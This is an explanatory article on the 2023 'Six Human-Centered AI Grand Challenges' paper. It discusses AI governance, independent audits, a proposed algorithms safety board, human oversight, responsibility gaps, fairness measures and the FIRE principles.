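# AI governance, independent oversight and responsible design in Ozlem Ozmen Garibay's "Six Grand Challenges" paper

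## The paper and the oversight proposals it built on, 2016–2021

*Six Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Grand Challenges* (Ozmen Garibay, Winslow and colleagues, 2023) is a research agenda that 26 specialists published in the *International Journal of Human–Computer Interaction*. They ask researchers, companies and governments to build AI that improves people's lives and leaves them in charge of it. The lead author, Ozlem Ozmen Garibay, is a computer scientist who directs the Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Research Lab at the University of Central Florida, according to her faculty page.

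The authors sort their agenda into six challenges:

1. AI should serve human well-being, which covers both feeling good and living a meaningful, fully functioning life.
2. Designers should build AI responsibly, which includes dealing with "responsibility gaps", cases of harm for which no person can fittingly answer.
3. AI should respect people's privacy.
4. Developers need design and evaluation methods that keep people in control over a system's whole life, from data collection to retirement.
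5. AI needs governance and independent oversight, for which the authors lay down five ground rules.
6. AI should interact with people in ways that respect how human thinking works and where its limits lie.

### How the text came about

Ben Shneiderman, a University of Maryland computer scientist known for work on human–computer interaction, started the project, and Garibay and Brent Winslow led it, according to HCI International's *Open Access White Paper*. HCI International, a conference series, sponsored the project and paid for open access.

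Work began in early 2021 with an online questionnaire and discussion about the obstacles to human-centered AI, its scientific opportunities and the research it needed. The authors then used concept mapping, which sorts many opinions into related clusters, and ranked the resulting areas through an online questionnaire. On 26 July 2021 they presented the results at a public conference session under four headings: trustworthy AI, decision making and its impact on humans, human–AI collaboration, and a human-centered future for AI. A closed one-day meeting on 27 July condensed the material into six challenges, and team members then wrote a description of each.

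The recommendations reflect what 26 informed people from computer science, psychology, engineering and medicine were willing to endorse after discussion. Their agreement does not show that any of the measures work, and it is weak evidence of opinion outside the group. The organisers recruited volunteers through professional networks, so people already sympathetic to the approach were more likely to join. The organisers tried to include members of under-represented groups, but six of the 26 participants worked at Garibay's own university and only one, Wei Xu of Zhejiang University, gave an Asian affiliation. Ozmen Garibay and colleagues describe their method but report no ranking scores or disagreements, so readers cannot tell which points all 26 actively supported and which most of them merely accepted.

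Shneiderman, who started the project, had been campaigning for independent oversight since 2016. The inclusion of oversight among the six challenges shows that his colleagues accepted the idea, but it hardly counts as separate evidence for it.

### Human control and outside review

Human-centered AI (HCAI) means designing AI to augment people and keep them in control, and judging it by its effects on them. Much of the 2023 paper's version comes from Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Engineers had long relied on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale from 1978, which runs from a computer that offers no assistance to one that decides everything and ignores the human. On that scale, every increase in automation reduces human control.

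Shneiderman instead put automation and control on separate axes. A piano is low on automation and high on control. An airbag is the reverse, since nobody could react in time to work it by hand. A surgical robot can be high on both, because the automation lets a surgeon cut more precisely in hard-to-reach organs. That combination is the goal for complex and poorly understood tasks.

Human-centered researchers disagree about how far to treat the machine as a partner. Shneiderman rejects describing computers as teammates or collaborators. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, accepts AI systems as possible collaborators, provided that people keep the leading role and ultimate authority. Both men co-authored the 2023 paper, and they agree that people should have the final say.

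Human oversight, in which a person watches a system in use and can correct it, is one way to secure that last word. Canada's government, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI. Independent oversight means that a body the maker does not control reviews the system or the maker. The Boeing 737 MAX shows why the two need separate treatment. Its automated MCAS system depended on a single angle-of-attack sensor. Shneiderman recounts that the designers believed the system could not fail, so the user manual did not describe it and pilots got no training in switching to manual override. Pilots could not supervise software they had not been told about. Someone independent of the company should examine both it and the design to judge whether one sensor is enough and whether the manual is complete.

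Shneiderman assigned reliability to good technical practice, safety to management, and trustworthiness to independent oversight. His list of overseers includes regulators, professional bodies, certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, accounting firms and insurers. It also includes "companies with proven capacity" to build and maintain technology, which is odd because even a company with an excellent record cannot provide independent oversight of itself.

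### The National Algorithms Safety Board

The proposal for outside review dates from Shneiderman's November 2016 opinion article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *ML Safety by Design*, a post by the computing society ACM's AI group (SIGAI), quotes the article's central passage, which recommends planning oversight, continuous monitoring and retrospective analysis of disasters. All three already existed in industry and government. In the lecture slides *Algorithmic Accountability* (May 2017), Shneiderman matched them with familiar institutions.

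Planning oversight takes place before anyone uses the system and is modeled on the zoning board. In a 2017 Science Friday radio interview, *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?*, Shneiderman compared reviewing a widely used algorithm to reviewing the plans for a house, after which an inspector visits the finished building and issues a certificate of occupancy. Builders follow codes that took years to agree on, and he expected each industry to need a decade or more to develop similar rules for algorithms.

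The model for continuous monitoring is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which supervises banks while they do business. Similarly, a board of knowledgeable people with advanced software would monitor algorithms while they are in use.

The model for retrospective analysis is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air, rail and sea accidents and publishes its findings. Congress made the NTSB independent of other agencies and funds it separately because it often has to investigate their work. Shneiderman wanted a National Algorithms Safety Board with some of the same qualities. It would hold open proceedings and issue public reports, and it might have subpoena power, the legal power to compel evidence. He cited airbags as an example of learning from failure. They save about 2,500 lives a year, but early designs killed about 100 children and others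 a year until engineers improved them.

The models differ considerably in power. A zoning board can refuse permission, whereas the NTSB investigates and recommends. When the interviewer asked whether the new board would have enforcement power, Shneiderman called that the right question but left open how binding its recommendations would be. He told Science Friday that people usually regard planning oversight as regulation, and that a purely investigative board would still be valuable. He also wanted to end "hold harmless" contracts, which free software developers from liability for failures and so make it easier for them to ignore a damning public report.

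The form of the board remained unsettled. In 2019, according to GeekWire, Shneiderman suggested that it might become a team of algorithm experts who join other agencies' investigations, in fields from health care to financial markets. Two months after the grand challenges paper appeared, Shneiderman (2023) was still asking, in *Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board?*, whether a board was needed and whether existing agencies, accounting firms or insurers could do the work.

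### Fifteen recommendations on three levels

By then Shneiderman had developed a much broader scheme, in which a national board was no longer central. *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI* (Shneiderman, 2020) lists 15 recommendations and assigns them to the people who would have to carry them out.

| Level | Aim | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Reliable systems | Audit trails and analysis tools; software engineering workflows; verification and validation testing; bias testing; explainable user interfaces |
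| Organisation | Safety culture | Leadership commitment; hiring and training for safety; reports of failures and near misses; internal review boards; alignment with industry standards |
| Industry | Trustworthy certification | Government regulation; external audits by accounting firms; insurers' compensation for failures; civil society groups; professional organisations and research institutes |

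Most of the other checks depend on evidence from the audit trail. GeekWire quoted Shneiderman's slogan for it: "A flight data recorder for every robot, a flight data recorder for every algorithm." The log would record the machine's actions and the history of who designed, coded, tested and revised the system, according to Research Features, a magazine that summarised the recommendations. Shneiderman had pointed out in 2017 that no standards existed for such logs, and that analysts lacked tools to find a pattern in a million or a billion lines of them.

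At the organisational level, managers would collect reports of failures and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are more common than disasters, and managers can learn from them without the harm a disaster causes. He modelled this on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System and the US Food and Drug Administration's system for adverse events. An internal review board would meet every month, as hospital boards do, to review the reports and consider future plans. Such a board may be candid and useful, but it is not independent oversight because the company appoints it.

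At the industry level, Shneiderman proposed that the firms that audit corporate accounts learn to review AI projects too, and recommend improvements. He thought companies would probably follow the advice, because these firms often have close relationships with their clients' internal audit committees. That closeness could also make an auditor reluctant to deliver bad news. Insurers have a clearer motive, since they pay when a system fails. They could refuse to cover an AI system that doesn't meet set requirements, much as they have long made builders follow fire and structural codes.

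Shneiderman anticipated several objections, including some critics' view that the engineering practices are an impractical luxury when innovation moves so fast. He answered that audit trails and testing take effort at the start but reduce injuries, damage and later expense. That is plausible for an aircraft maker, which pays heavily for a crash, but less so for a firm whose errors harm job applicants who never learn why they were rejected.

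Sceptics also doubt that a safety culture can survive short schedules, tight budgets and competition, and expect commitment to it to be modest and brief. Shneiderman proposes an annual safety report with standard measures, together with independent oversight. He thereby concedes much of the sceptics' point, because he relies on outside pressure to keep the organisation honest.

Another worry is capture, in which industry experts dominate the professional bodies that write standards and push for weaker ones. Shneiderman recommended diverse membership and open reporting, and cited the Partnership on AI's public database of incidents. Openness makes capture easier to see but does not reduce the companies' votes. As more encouraging evidence, he cited outside pressure from the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group that got large technology companies to reduce gender and racial bias in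 their facial recognition products within about two years.

The scheme was as much a research programme as a set of tested practices. Research Features noted that no industry is likely to implement all 15 recommendations and that each still needs validation. One difficulty is that a self-driving car or a health records system combines chips, training data, web services and maintenance from many suppliers, any of which may change from one day to the next, so the whole system may be unsafe even if each part is good. Shneiderman himself expected wide adoption to take decades.

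### Independent audit in 2021

In 2021, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues developed the recommendation about outside auditors into a separate proposal, *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, which set out what an auditor would examine. Its 20 authors included a former NTSB chairman, an employee of the reinsurer Swiss Re and the head of ForHumanity, a non-profit whose work on audit trails the 2023 paper cites. A survey they cite had found 84 sets of ethical principles, but they were dissatisfied with these because principles give little practical help to people who design or run a system.

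Their audit begins with a risk assessment before deployment. Developers list the ways the system could endanger the public, rate each harm by probability and severity, and choose measures against it, including how much human oversight the system needs. For well-understood features, they can use formal methods to check safety mathematically. When nobody can list all the situations a system may meet, they rely on stress tests. Developers disclose the known risks and countermeasures even if they cannot explain the algorithm. If the system keeps learning after launch, the assessment continues, because the original assumptions may no longer be true.

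Once the system is running, an audit trail records what it does and in what circumstances. What is logged depends on the sector. A medical device, for example, might log every keypress along with the time and sensor states. After an accident or near miss, investigators combine the log with witness testimony and physical evidence to establish what happened and why. Falco and colleagues would require companies to publish anonymised data, which goes further than aviation, where disclosure of individual incidents is voluntary. They acknowledge that most AI systems lacked standard recorders and investigation procedures.

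The remaining part, adherence, concerns the rules of the place and sector where the system works. For example, a care robot must satisfy both a city's privacy requirements and health care regulations. National oversight boards, one per industry, would rule on doubtful cases and could set up local committees. The authors preferred many small boards to one large regulator because they expected small boards to be more agile, and they accepted that this would cost more.

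To make all this auditable, a consensus process would turn laws, guidelines and good practice into rules that can only be marked compliant or non-compliant. Binary rules let different auditors reach the same verdict and are harder to evade than a promise to be fair. They also bias audits towards what is easy to verify. An auditor can confirm that a company carried out a risk assessment, but whoever writes the rule must judge how much remaining risk is acceptable.

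Companies would submit to audits under pressure from insurers, courts and legislators. UMIACS's *How Can We Make AI Safe?* (2021), a University of Maryland news story, explains that an insurer could demand an audit before issuing a policy, or charge lower premiums for self-driving cars with documented safety records. Courts could treat the safeguards as part of the care an operator owes the public. Legislators could offer tax benefits first and impose legal requirements later, once they understood the risks better.

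### How far the accounting analogy holds

Falco and colleagues took financial auditing as their model. After the United States adopted its Generally Accepted Accounting Principles in 1973, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, made listed companies apply them in less than 18 months. Investors could then rely on financial reports without seeing a company's books. The parallel works well for secrecy, because an AI auditor could inspect confidential material and publish a verdict, giving the public some assurance without revealing the company's designs.

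The accounting rules, however, had a regulator with legal authority behind them and a common unit, money. Falco and colleagues wanted to start with incentives and sector boards, and they wrote that minimum specifications for highly automated systems, a kind of building code, did not yet exist. The audits also differ because accounts mostly describe what a company has already done, while an AI audit has to support a forecast about a system that may behave differently with new data or in a new setting.

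Falco and colleagues write that people trust independently audited financial reports "with the exception of malfeasance and fraud", and give Enron as the example. The energy company collapsed in 2001 after concealing debts in accounts that its outside auditor had approved. The exception is a problem because it excludes the cases where an outside check matters most, when a company has something to hide, such as an AI developer concealing a known defect.

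The article returns to this point later, when it discusses the principal–agent problem, in which an auditor may put its own interest, or that of a paying client, ahead of the public's. It notes that AI auditors were not then legally liable for falsifying information and risked only their reputations. It proposes licensing auditors and punishing misconduct with fines and disbarment, so that an auditor would lose more from a false report than a client could offer. Financial auditors work under such sanctions, but for AI auditors they were only a proposal in 2021. The comparison with financial auditing therefore showed what AI auditing might become, but gave little reason to trust the first AI audits.

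Falco and colleagues also limited their case to safety, including physical, emotional and financial safety, and concentrated on life-critical uses in fields such as transport and health care. They thought the same principles might help with environmental damage or social justice but did not argue for it. Falco, Shneiderman and Marina Jirotka of the University of Oxford co-wrote both this article and the 2023 paper, which also proposes outside verification of ethical claims and carbon accounts. Pass-or-fail rules for those would require agreement on what counts as fair or green enough, and the 2021 proposal includes no method for reaching it.

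## Responsible design and accountability in the 2023 paper

Ozmen Garibay and colleagues use "responsible design of AI" as an umbrella term for efforts to address the legal, ethical and moral questions that AI raises. The term covers both a set of principles for designers, usually explainability, fairness, accountability and privacy, and an organisation's written account of how it handles the harm its AI may do to outsiders. The authors admit that the concept has blurry boundaries, that people treat its parts as synonyms, and that a single definition is hard to find. They also admit that a company may adopt a responsible AI framework to govern its technology, to improve its image, or both.

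Until there is an agreed definition of responsible design, nobody can show that a company's claim to practise it is false. "Six Grand Challenges" therefore calls for a taxonomy, an agreed classification of the concepts, that policymakers could build on, but it does not attempt one.

The paper's advice on advertising is easier to act on. "Six Grand Challenges" cites the legal dispute over whether Tesla may call its driver-assistance system "Autopilot", a name that may lead drivers to expect more than the car can do. It recommends that the wording of advertisements match how much responsibility a user can safely hand over, and it calls for research on what lay people take such words to mean. A regulator could test that with ordinary drivers.

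### Compensation and retribution

Someone harmed by an AI system may want compensation and may also want the wrongdoer punished. Private law, which deals with compensation, already treats companies and other non-human entities as actors that can owe damages. When the paper was written in 2022, the law usually classed robots as products, so a victim could claim under product liability. Some scholars had asked whether an AI system could become a legal person, which would also give it rights such as freedom of speech.

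Criminal law is harder to adapt because it generally requires intent. Countries disagree about whether anything other than a human can commit a crime, although American prosecutors can charge corporations. Ozmen Garibay and colleagues describe three ways, taken from the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, that AI might figure in an American prosecution. A person may use the system as an innocent tool, or may negligently ignore its foreseeable behavior, and in both cases prosecutors can charge a human. In the third, the system itself is liable, but lawyers still dispute whether a machine can have criminal intent.

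Courts had resolved little of this, partly because companies prefer to settle out of court after accidents with autonomous vehicles. These settlements compensate victims but set no precedent for later cases.

Even full compensation may leave what philosophers call a retribution gap. People who feel wronged tend to look for a perpetrator and want them punished. A machine without self-awareness or moral consciousness is a poor target for blame, and the authors doubt that punishing its maker would satisfy victims, especially if responsibility is spread across the company. Their prediction is plausible, but they support it with general research on punishment, not with studies of people whom AI has harmed.

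### Does naming a responsible party close the gap?

Responsibility for an AI system becomes diffuse partly because so many people contribute to it, which ethicists call the problem of many hands. Designers, engineers and adopters each determine part of the system's behaviour before it acts, and its components may come through supply chains that cross several countries. If the system then learns from data, its decisions are even harder to trace to any one contributor.

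Machine advice also weakens people's sense of responsibility, so leaving the final decision to a human does not solve the problem. Ozmen Garibay and colleagues cite research in which people followed advice from algorithms more readily than advice from other people, and were reluctant to admit how strongly the algorithms had influenced them. The authors expect such people to feel less responsible for the outcome, and onlookers to judge them less responsible too.

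"Six Grand Challenges" proposes two remedies. The people along the AI's production chain should be clearly responsible for ethical decisions. Institutions should answer for the algorithms they deploy or use as if their staff had done the same work by hand. This would give institutions a reason to insist on explainable systems from the start.

The rule for institutions helps most with compensation, since a bank could not escape a claim over a refused loan by blaming its software. It also suits cases where liability depends on outcomes, such as disparate impact, in which a neutral policy disadvantages one group even though nobody intended it. The rule helps less where liability depends on intent. An algorithm may turn away members of a minority without anyone having chosen to, unlike a loan officer who does so deliberately, and it is unclear what answering for the algorithm's decision "as for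 a manual act" would mean.

The production chain is a weaker answer because it includes many parties, and "Six Grand Challenges" does not explain how to divide responsibility among them. Unless a contract or statute specifies which supplier is responsible for which decision, the victim still does not know which of them to hold accountable.

A law can always name someone as responsible, but that closes a responsibility gap only if the person deserves the blame, which requires that they could have known about the danger and done something about it. The paper describes a case in which the physicians nominally in charge could do neither very well. An algorithm rated a patient as having a high risk of overdose, and the physicians, who had little means of checking the rating, generally went along with it, so the patient did not get adequate pain treatment. The patient had to confront the company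 and eventually discovered that prescriptions for the patient's dog had distorted the score. Holding the physicians responsible would have given the patient someone to sue, but it would not have helped the physicians find the error.

### When a human overseer is really in control

According to a 2023 news article from UCF, Garibay's university, humans must keep "complete control over and responsibility for" the behaviour and outcomes of AI systems. The wording comes from the article's summary of the sixth challenge and is not presented as a quotation from Garibay.

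"Six Grand Challenges" includes a table, adapted from work by Hussein Abbass, that lists risks at every level of human control. Even under absolute control, information overload and limited human reasoning can cause serious errors. At the low end, the AI interprets the situation, makes the decision and is able to carry it out, while the human only has authority to approve. The table describes that person's accountability as "blinded". The paper recommends "meaningful human control" for life-critical and ethically sensitive systems but does not define the phrase.

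A later paper, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), adopts four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work by Sarah Sterz and others. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own conduct (they must not be exhausted, for example), and the motivation to do the job properly.

In four workshops, Faas and colleagues then observed experts in psychology and computer science overseeing an AI system that graded student tests. The experts had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops show that someone with the formal power to correct every grade may lack the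 time to use it well, but they were small and aimed at designing better interfaces, so they do not show how many errors such overseers miss.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) turn the conditions into questions that an organisation can ask about a particular oversight post. Does the overseer receive the relevant information, notice the warning signs and interpret them correctly? Does the overseer have the authority, the skill and a workable way to intervene in the time available? When the researchers applied their template to a hiring system, they found by writing down the roles that responsibility might become blurred between two designated overseers, which means the many-hands problem can recur in an arrangement meant to solve it.

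Gaube and colleagues warn that if these conditions fail, oversight creates an illusion of control, and overseers can become scapegoats for designers or employers. They also describe a dilemma that better rules cannot easily remove, in which people who rely on AI get less practice at the work and so lose the expertise they need to oversee it. For systems made of several interacting AI agents, they think real-time human oversight may be infeasible and developers may have to build in limits before deployment.

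Evidence on human oversight is still limited. *Keeping an Eye on AI* is mainly a conceptual framework, and it applies the template to four uses without measuring whether it prevented harm. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most writing on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, and researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work. Still, there is good reason not to assume that a human in the loop is a safeguard. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) points out that people often oversee algorithms poorly, yet trust a system more when they hear that a human is involved. An ineffective overseer can therefore make a system look safer than it is.

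### Explanations for developers and for users

Overseers need to understand what they oversee, so explainability is a large part of the 2023 paper's account of accountability. The paper distinguishes developers, who want detailed explanations of the model's attributes so that they can examine how it works, from end users, who want a more general account. Most interfaces serve only one of these groups, and Ozmen Garibay and colleagues thought that systems serving both were still at an early stage.

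"Six Grand Challenges" also says that explanations should cover the people who shaped a system before its release, because designers' choices build values into it. Explanations are most needed after a failure, when those affected want assurance that the mistake will not happen again, and when a system makes ethical decisions, such as who receives a scarce medical resource. If an institution cannot explain itself in these cases, people may lose trust in both the institution and its software.

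However, "Six Grand Challenges" favours limits on transparency. It says that people sometimes avoid information to protect their self-image, and that users should be able to bypass explanations in some applications. This is hard to reconcile with its demand that users question the machine's output, since the users who skip an explanation may be the ones who most need it. The paper calls this tension the biggest challenge for explanations but offers no rule for resolving it.

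An explanation also does not guarantee understanding. The paper warns that explanation methods can themselves be wrong and can lead users to trust a system too much. Gaube and colleagues likewise conclude from later research that explainability has had limited success in helping people intervene reliably. Explanations may be necessary for accountability, but an institution does not fulfill its duty just by showing one.

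### Joining AI development to human-centered design

"Six Grand Challenges" proposes building these requirements into development from the start. AI developers usually train a system to maximise an objective function, a numerical score of success. The paper treats that score as only an engineering requirement and puts people's own objectives at the centre.

Engineers can test a self-driving car's pedestrian-detection software by comparing its output with correctly labelled video. They have no such reference for comfortable acceleration, which depends on the passengers, where they sit and how bumpy the ride is, so they have to test it with people in the car. The paper gives a cautionary example from recommender systems, where researchers spent years reducing the average error in predicted ratings. They reduced it greatly, but the average included errors on items that no user would ever see,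 and the resulting systems proved neither practical nor useful.

The proposed process runs the usual steps of AI development alongside a "double diamond", a design method in which a team explores many options and then narrows them down, first to choose a concept and again to develop it. A layer of people, principles and governance connects the two at every stage. This connection matters because many companies give AI and interface design to separate teams that communicate badly. Designers observe users early because a team has already spent much of its time and money by the time it tests a finished prototype. They can also test a function before it exists by having a person secretly play the part of the AI.

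Ozmen Garibay and colleagues concede that their framework is a collection of guidelines, with no guarantee that anyone will follow them. They also report that practitioners struggle to apply existing ethics checklists to their many daily decisions. They conclude that a governance structure has to establish and enforce the framework, which extends responsibility for responsible design beyond the design team.

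### Why an auditor needs to know which fairness measure applies

Enforcing fairness requires a standard, and there are several. Equalized odds, a common measure, requires a system to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in each group. In hiring, this means the system passes the same share of qualified applicants from each group, and the same share of unqualified applicants. Disparate impact, as usually defined, compares selection rates, which are the shares of all applicants in each group who pass.

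Suppose a hiring screener passes 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones, whichever group they belong to. Two groups of 100 people apply.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified applicants selected (80%) | 48 | 24 |
| Unqualified applicants | 40 | 70 |
| Unqualified applicants selected (10%) | 4 | 7 |
| Total selected | 52 | 31 |

Equalized odds hold exactly, but group B's selection rate is only 31/52, or about 60%, of group A's.

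If *q* is the share of qualified applicants in a group, the group's selection rate is 0.8*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*). The gap between the two groups' selection rates is therefore 0.7 times the difference in *q*, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, or 21 people. Whenever *q* differs between the groups, the screener can satisfy both measures only by passing qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which would make it useless.

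Forcing the selection rates to match also has a drawback. To bring group A down to 31, the company would have to reject at least 17 of the 48 qualified people it now selects. To bring group B up to 52, it would have to accept at least 22 unqualified people, since only 30 are qualified. But equalized odds depends on the label "qualified" being right. If the label comes from past managers who underrated group B, more than 30 people in that group may be qualified, and the measure will not show the injustice.

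If a law merely required fairness, the company could report equalized odds and a critic could report the selection rates, and both would be correct. Ozmen Garibay and colleagues therefore want the vague legal requirements for external audits made concrete, with safeguards for the choice of fairness measure. Developers can then work towards the measure by altering the training data, penalising unfairness during training or changing the cut-off scores afterwards. The authors do not say which measure the law should choose, but they describe the choice as one between giving people an equal probability of benefit and minimising harm to the least advantaged. This is a moral question, and an auditor has no special authority to settle it.

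The paper itself mixes up the measures, describing disparate impact in terms of true positive rates. By that description, the screener has no disparate impact, because its true positive rate is 80% in both groups. The standard definition, used in New York City's hiring audits, for example, compares selection rates. An auditor who followed the paper's wording would pass a system that the standard definition flags.

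### The challenges applied to ChatGPT

In *ChatGPT* (2023), Sison, Daza and colleagues used the six challenges to assess OpenAI's chatbot a few months after its release in November 2022. They worried most about its use for deception, and judged that its developers had fallen short on responsible design, privacy, human-centered design and governance.

On responsible design, Ozmen Garibay and colleagues found that OpenAI had not made clear, for instance in the user interface, who was legally and ethically responsible for what. Users could not tell why ChatGPT gave a particular answer, and gaps in liability and retribution remained. On human-centered design, they criticised the developers for misjudging the risks and for paying more attention to the objective function than to well-being. They thought it unconscionable that private individuals had published tools for detecting ChatGPT's text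 before OpenAI did. OpenAI's own detector caught only 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones.

Their position on responsibility is less demanding than the 2023 paper's. They invoke "buyer beware", arguing that users must take care because the model cannot take responsibility. But that is equally a reason to hold OpenAI responsible, and the 2023 paper warns against shifting risk to users who cannot check the model's output.

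Sison and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT's developers had taken too little account of existing and prospective standards and preferred to fix problems as they arose. OpenAI had released ChatGPT without certification from any independent body. These judgments concern an early version, and Sison and colleagues acknowledge that they relied heavily on news reports and technical blogs. It is also hard to blame OpenAI alone for the lack of certification, since "Six Grand Challenges" described the certification of AI products in 2023 as a trend that had barely begun.

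## Governance and independent oversight in the 2023 paper

Ozmen Garibay and colleagues base the fifth challenge on the premise that AI regulation should aim at human and environmental well-being, an aim they take from economics. They point to the Wellbeing Economy Alliance, which the governments of Iceland, New Zealand, Scotland and Wales support, and to Kate Raworth's "doughnut economics", which seeks to meet everyone's needs without exceeding what the planet can sustain.

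"Six Grand Challenges" finds both American and European policy insufficient for that aim. The United States puts competitive advantage first. Its 2019 American AI Initiative assumes that investment will bring breakthroughs and leadership, and does not measure the effects on people and the environment. The European Union starts from human rights, which the paper considers too narrow a basis during a crisis of climate, biodiversity and inequality.

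The contrast with Europe is weaker than it sounds, because the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines include societal and environmental well-being among their seven requirements for trustworthy AI. "Six Grand Challenges" concedes that this approach rests in theory on well-being, but objects that nobody oversees the expert committees that write such guidelines.

### Can well-being be the test?

The best reason to look beyond rights is that some harms do not clearly violate anyone's rights. Training a large model can emit a lot of carbon without wronging any identifiable person. A social media feed might protect its users' privacy and treat them all alike, yet still leave them lonelier. A well-being test would also stop governments from treating economic growth as proof of success. "Six Grand Challenges" argues that gross domestic product is a poor measure of a nation's welfare, especially if resources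 are unevenly distributed.

Rights protect individuals from being outweighed by benefits to others. Suppose a welfare agency's fraud-detection software saves a little money for millions of taxpayers but wrongly accuses a few hundred claimants. A regulator who added up well-being might approve it, whereas one who began with rights would ask whether the claimants had a fair hearing. The authors would clearly not want to sacrifice the claimants, since they also call for fairness and human rights, but they give no rule for such conflicts. They also don't say what to do when the interests of people and the planet conflict, as with a medical model that saves lives but uses a great deal of electricity.

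Measurement is another difficulty. The paper points to IEEE 7010-2020, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, whose standards arm employed co-author John Havens. It recommends that developers use such existing metrics from the start of design to "provably align" a system's measures of success with its desired output. An auditor could then at least compare agreed indicators before and after launch.

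"Provably" is too strong, though. If users report more stress a year after a product's launch, the cause may be the product or something unrelated, such as rising rents. The paper's research agenda still includes the question of how to assess AI's immediate and long-term effects on well-being. Developers may also optimise whichever indicator is easiest to improve, as the recommender researchers did with prediction error. Well-being seems more useful as a reason for choosing specific, checkable requirements than as a requirement itself.

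### The FIRE principles and their American source

The authors propose four guiding principles, which they call FIRE:

- Fairness means algorithms free of bias. The authors accept that some bias is inevitable, so in practice developers have to look for it, for example with open-source audit toolkits, and reduce it.
- Integrity means stable data and valid algorithms. Developers establish that the data suit the system's context and check this again periodically.
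- Resilience means technical robustness and compliance. A resilient system resists attack and adapts as conditions change.
- Explainability means transparency from the data through to the finished model, so that different stakeholders can reverse-engineer its decisions and understand the result.

The paper then extends each principle to cover well-being. Fairness includes economic justice and the efficient allocation of resources, and explainability includes making shareholder returns easy to calculate. An auditor would struggle to certify that a model promotes economic justice, though they can test whether it resists attack.

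The authors say that guidance from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, inspired the principles. Their source is a blog post by Andrew Smith, then director of the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection. According to Inside Global Tech's *AI Update FTC Provides Guidance on Use of AI and Algorithms* (2020), the post appeared on 8 April 2020 and contained five principles. In *Using Artificial Intelligence and Algorithms*, Smith (2020) told companies to be transparent, explain their decisions, make them fair, keep their data and models sound, and hold themselves accountable.

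Smith illustrated what outside review can do under the heading of accountability, which the FIRE acronym does not include. A health algorithm meant to direct care to the sickest patients had favoured healthier white patients over sicker black ones. The employees who used it meant well, and outside observers discovered the problem by testing it independently. The case shows that good intentions inside an organisation are not enough, though one case cannot show how often outsiders succeed. The 2023 paper makes independent oversight a separate ground rule but does not use this example to support it.

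Smith also tied much of his advice to existing law, whereas FIRE carries no legal duties or penalties. For example, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons, and RealPage paid a $3 million penalty for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that its reports on housing applicants were accurate.

Part of Smith's guidance no longer reflects FTC policy. Smith warned lenders that the agency could act under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act if their use of zip codes had a disparate impact on an ethnic group. He advised them to test for this before using an algorithm and periodically afterwards. In an August 2026 policy statement, the FTC wrote that it "will no longer pursue disparate-impact claims in any context" and that it had never had the legal authority to do so. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objected in the FTC press release that such claims impose liability without evidence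 that anyone intended to discriminate.

The FTC will still pursue intentional discrimination in lending, according to *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and Unfair Discrimination Enforcement*, a briefing by the law firm Husch Blackwell. That does not cover the unintended harm that biased algorithms often cause.

Other parts of the post have fared better. The duties Smith drew from the Fair Credit Reporting Act come from Congress and do not depend on a blog post. His warning against deceiving consumers also has a successor of sorts in a proposed statement on which the FTC invited comments in 2026. It says AI companies may break the law if they distort a system's outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. The proposal applies the ban on deception to a very different concern from Smith's, which was fake profiles and secret data collection.

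In March 2025, the FTC removed four years of business guidance from its website, according to a Wired report cited by the news site Common Dreams. Smith's post predates that guidance, but the 2023 paper also cites a 2021 FTC post that may have been removed. FIRE is still usable as a set of ethical principles, but its fairness principle can't be presented as having the FTC's current support, which the agency weakened without any change in the statute.

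### Governance from law to conscience

"Six Grand Challenges" places ways of governing AI on a continuum from legislation, where a breach has serious consequences, to personal moral decisions, which may be private and have no consequences. The paper assigns a task to each level.

| Level | Form of governance | Task |
|---|---|---|
| International | Legislation | Require attention to human and environmental well-being, with the EU's AI Act as a first instrument |
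| Sectoral | Regulation | Adopt and standardise independent oversight |
| Industrial | Standards | Agree on certification of responsible design, with concise information for users |
| Institutional | Codes of practice | Keep consulting stakeholders across countries, sectors and social strata |
| Community | Training | Teach people about AI's risks and benefits |
| Personal | Individual responsibility | Learn about environmental effects and other people's needs, and choose accordingly |

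The levels also differ in how close they are to the behaviour they govern. A developer decides on training data as part of the work itself, while a statute comes from outside it, usually after something has gone wrong. Ozmen Garibay and colleagues cite the UK's online harms legislation, which they date to a 2017 proposal and thought might not take effect until 2024. Lawmakers had to alter it substantially because technology and society kept changing. While a law is pending, people may lose trust in a technology that is harming them.

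"Six Grand Challenges" therefore favours prospective governance, which tries to prevent harm by improving the development process. Its main example is Responsible Innovation, a method in which developers anticipate consequences, reflect on their aims, engage with the public and respond to what they learn. Britain built this method into the funding of its doctoral training centres. The paper suggests that if such methods work, there may be less need for more distant kinds of governance.

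Ozmen Garibay and colleagues admit that existing tools are inadequate. They found no code of conduct designed to address AI's effects on society. The codes they knew of mostly dealt with the behaviour of individuals and sometimes organisations, and did little to encourage engagement with the wider public.

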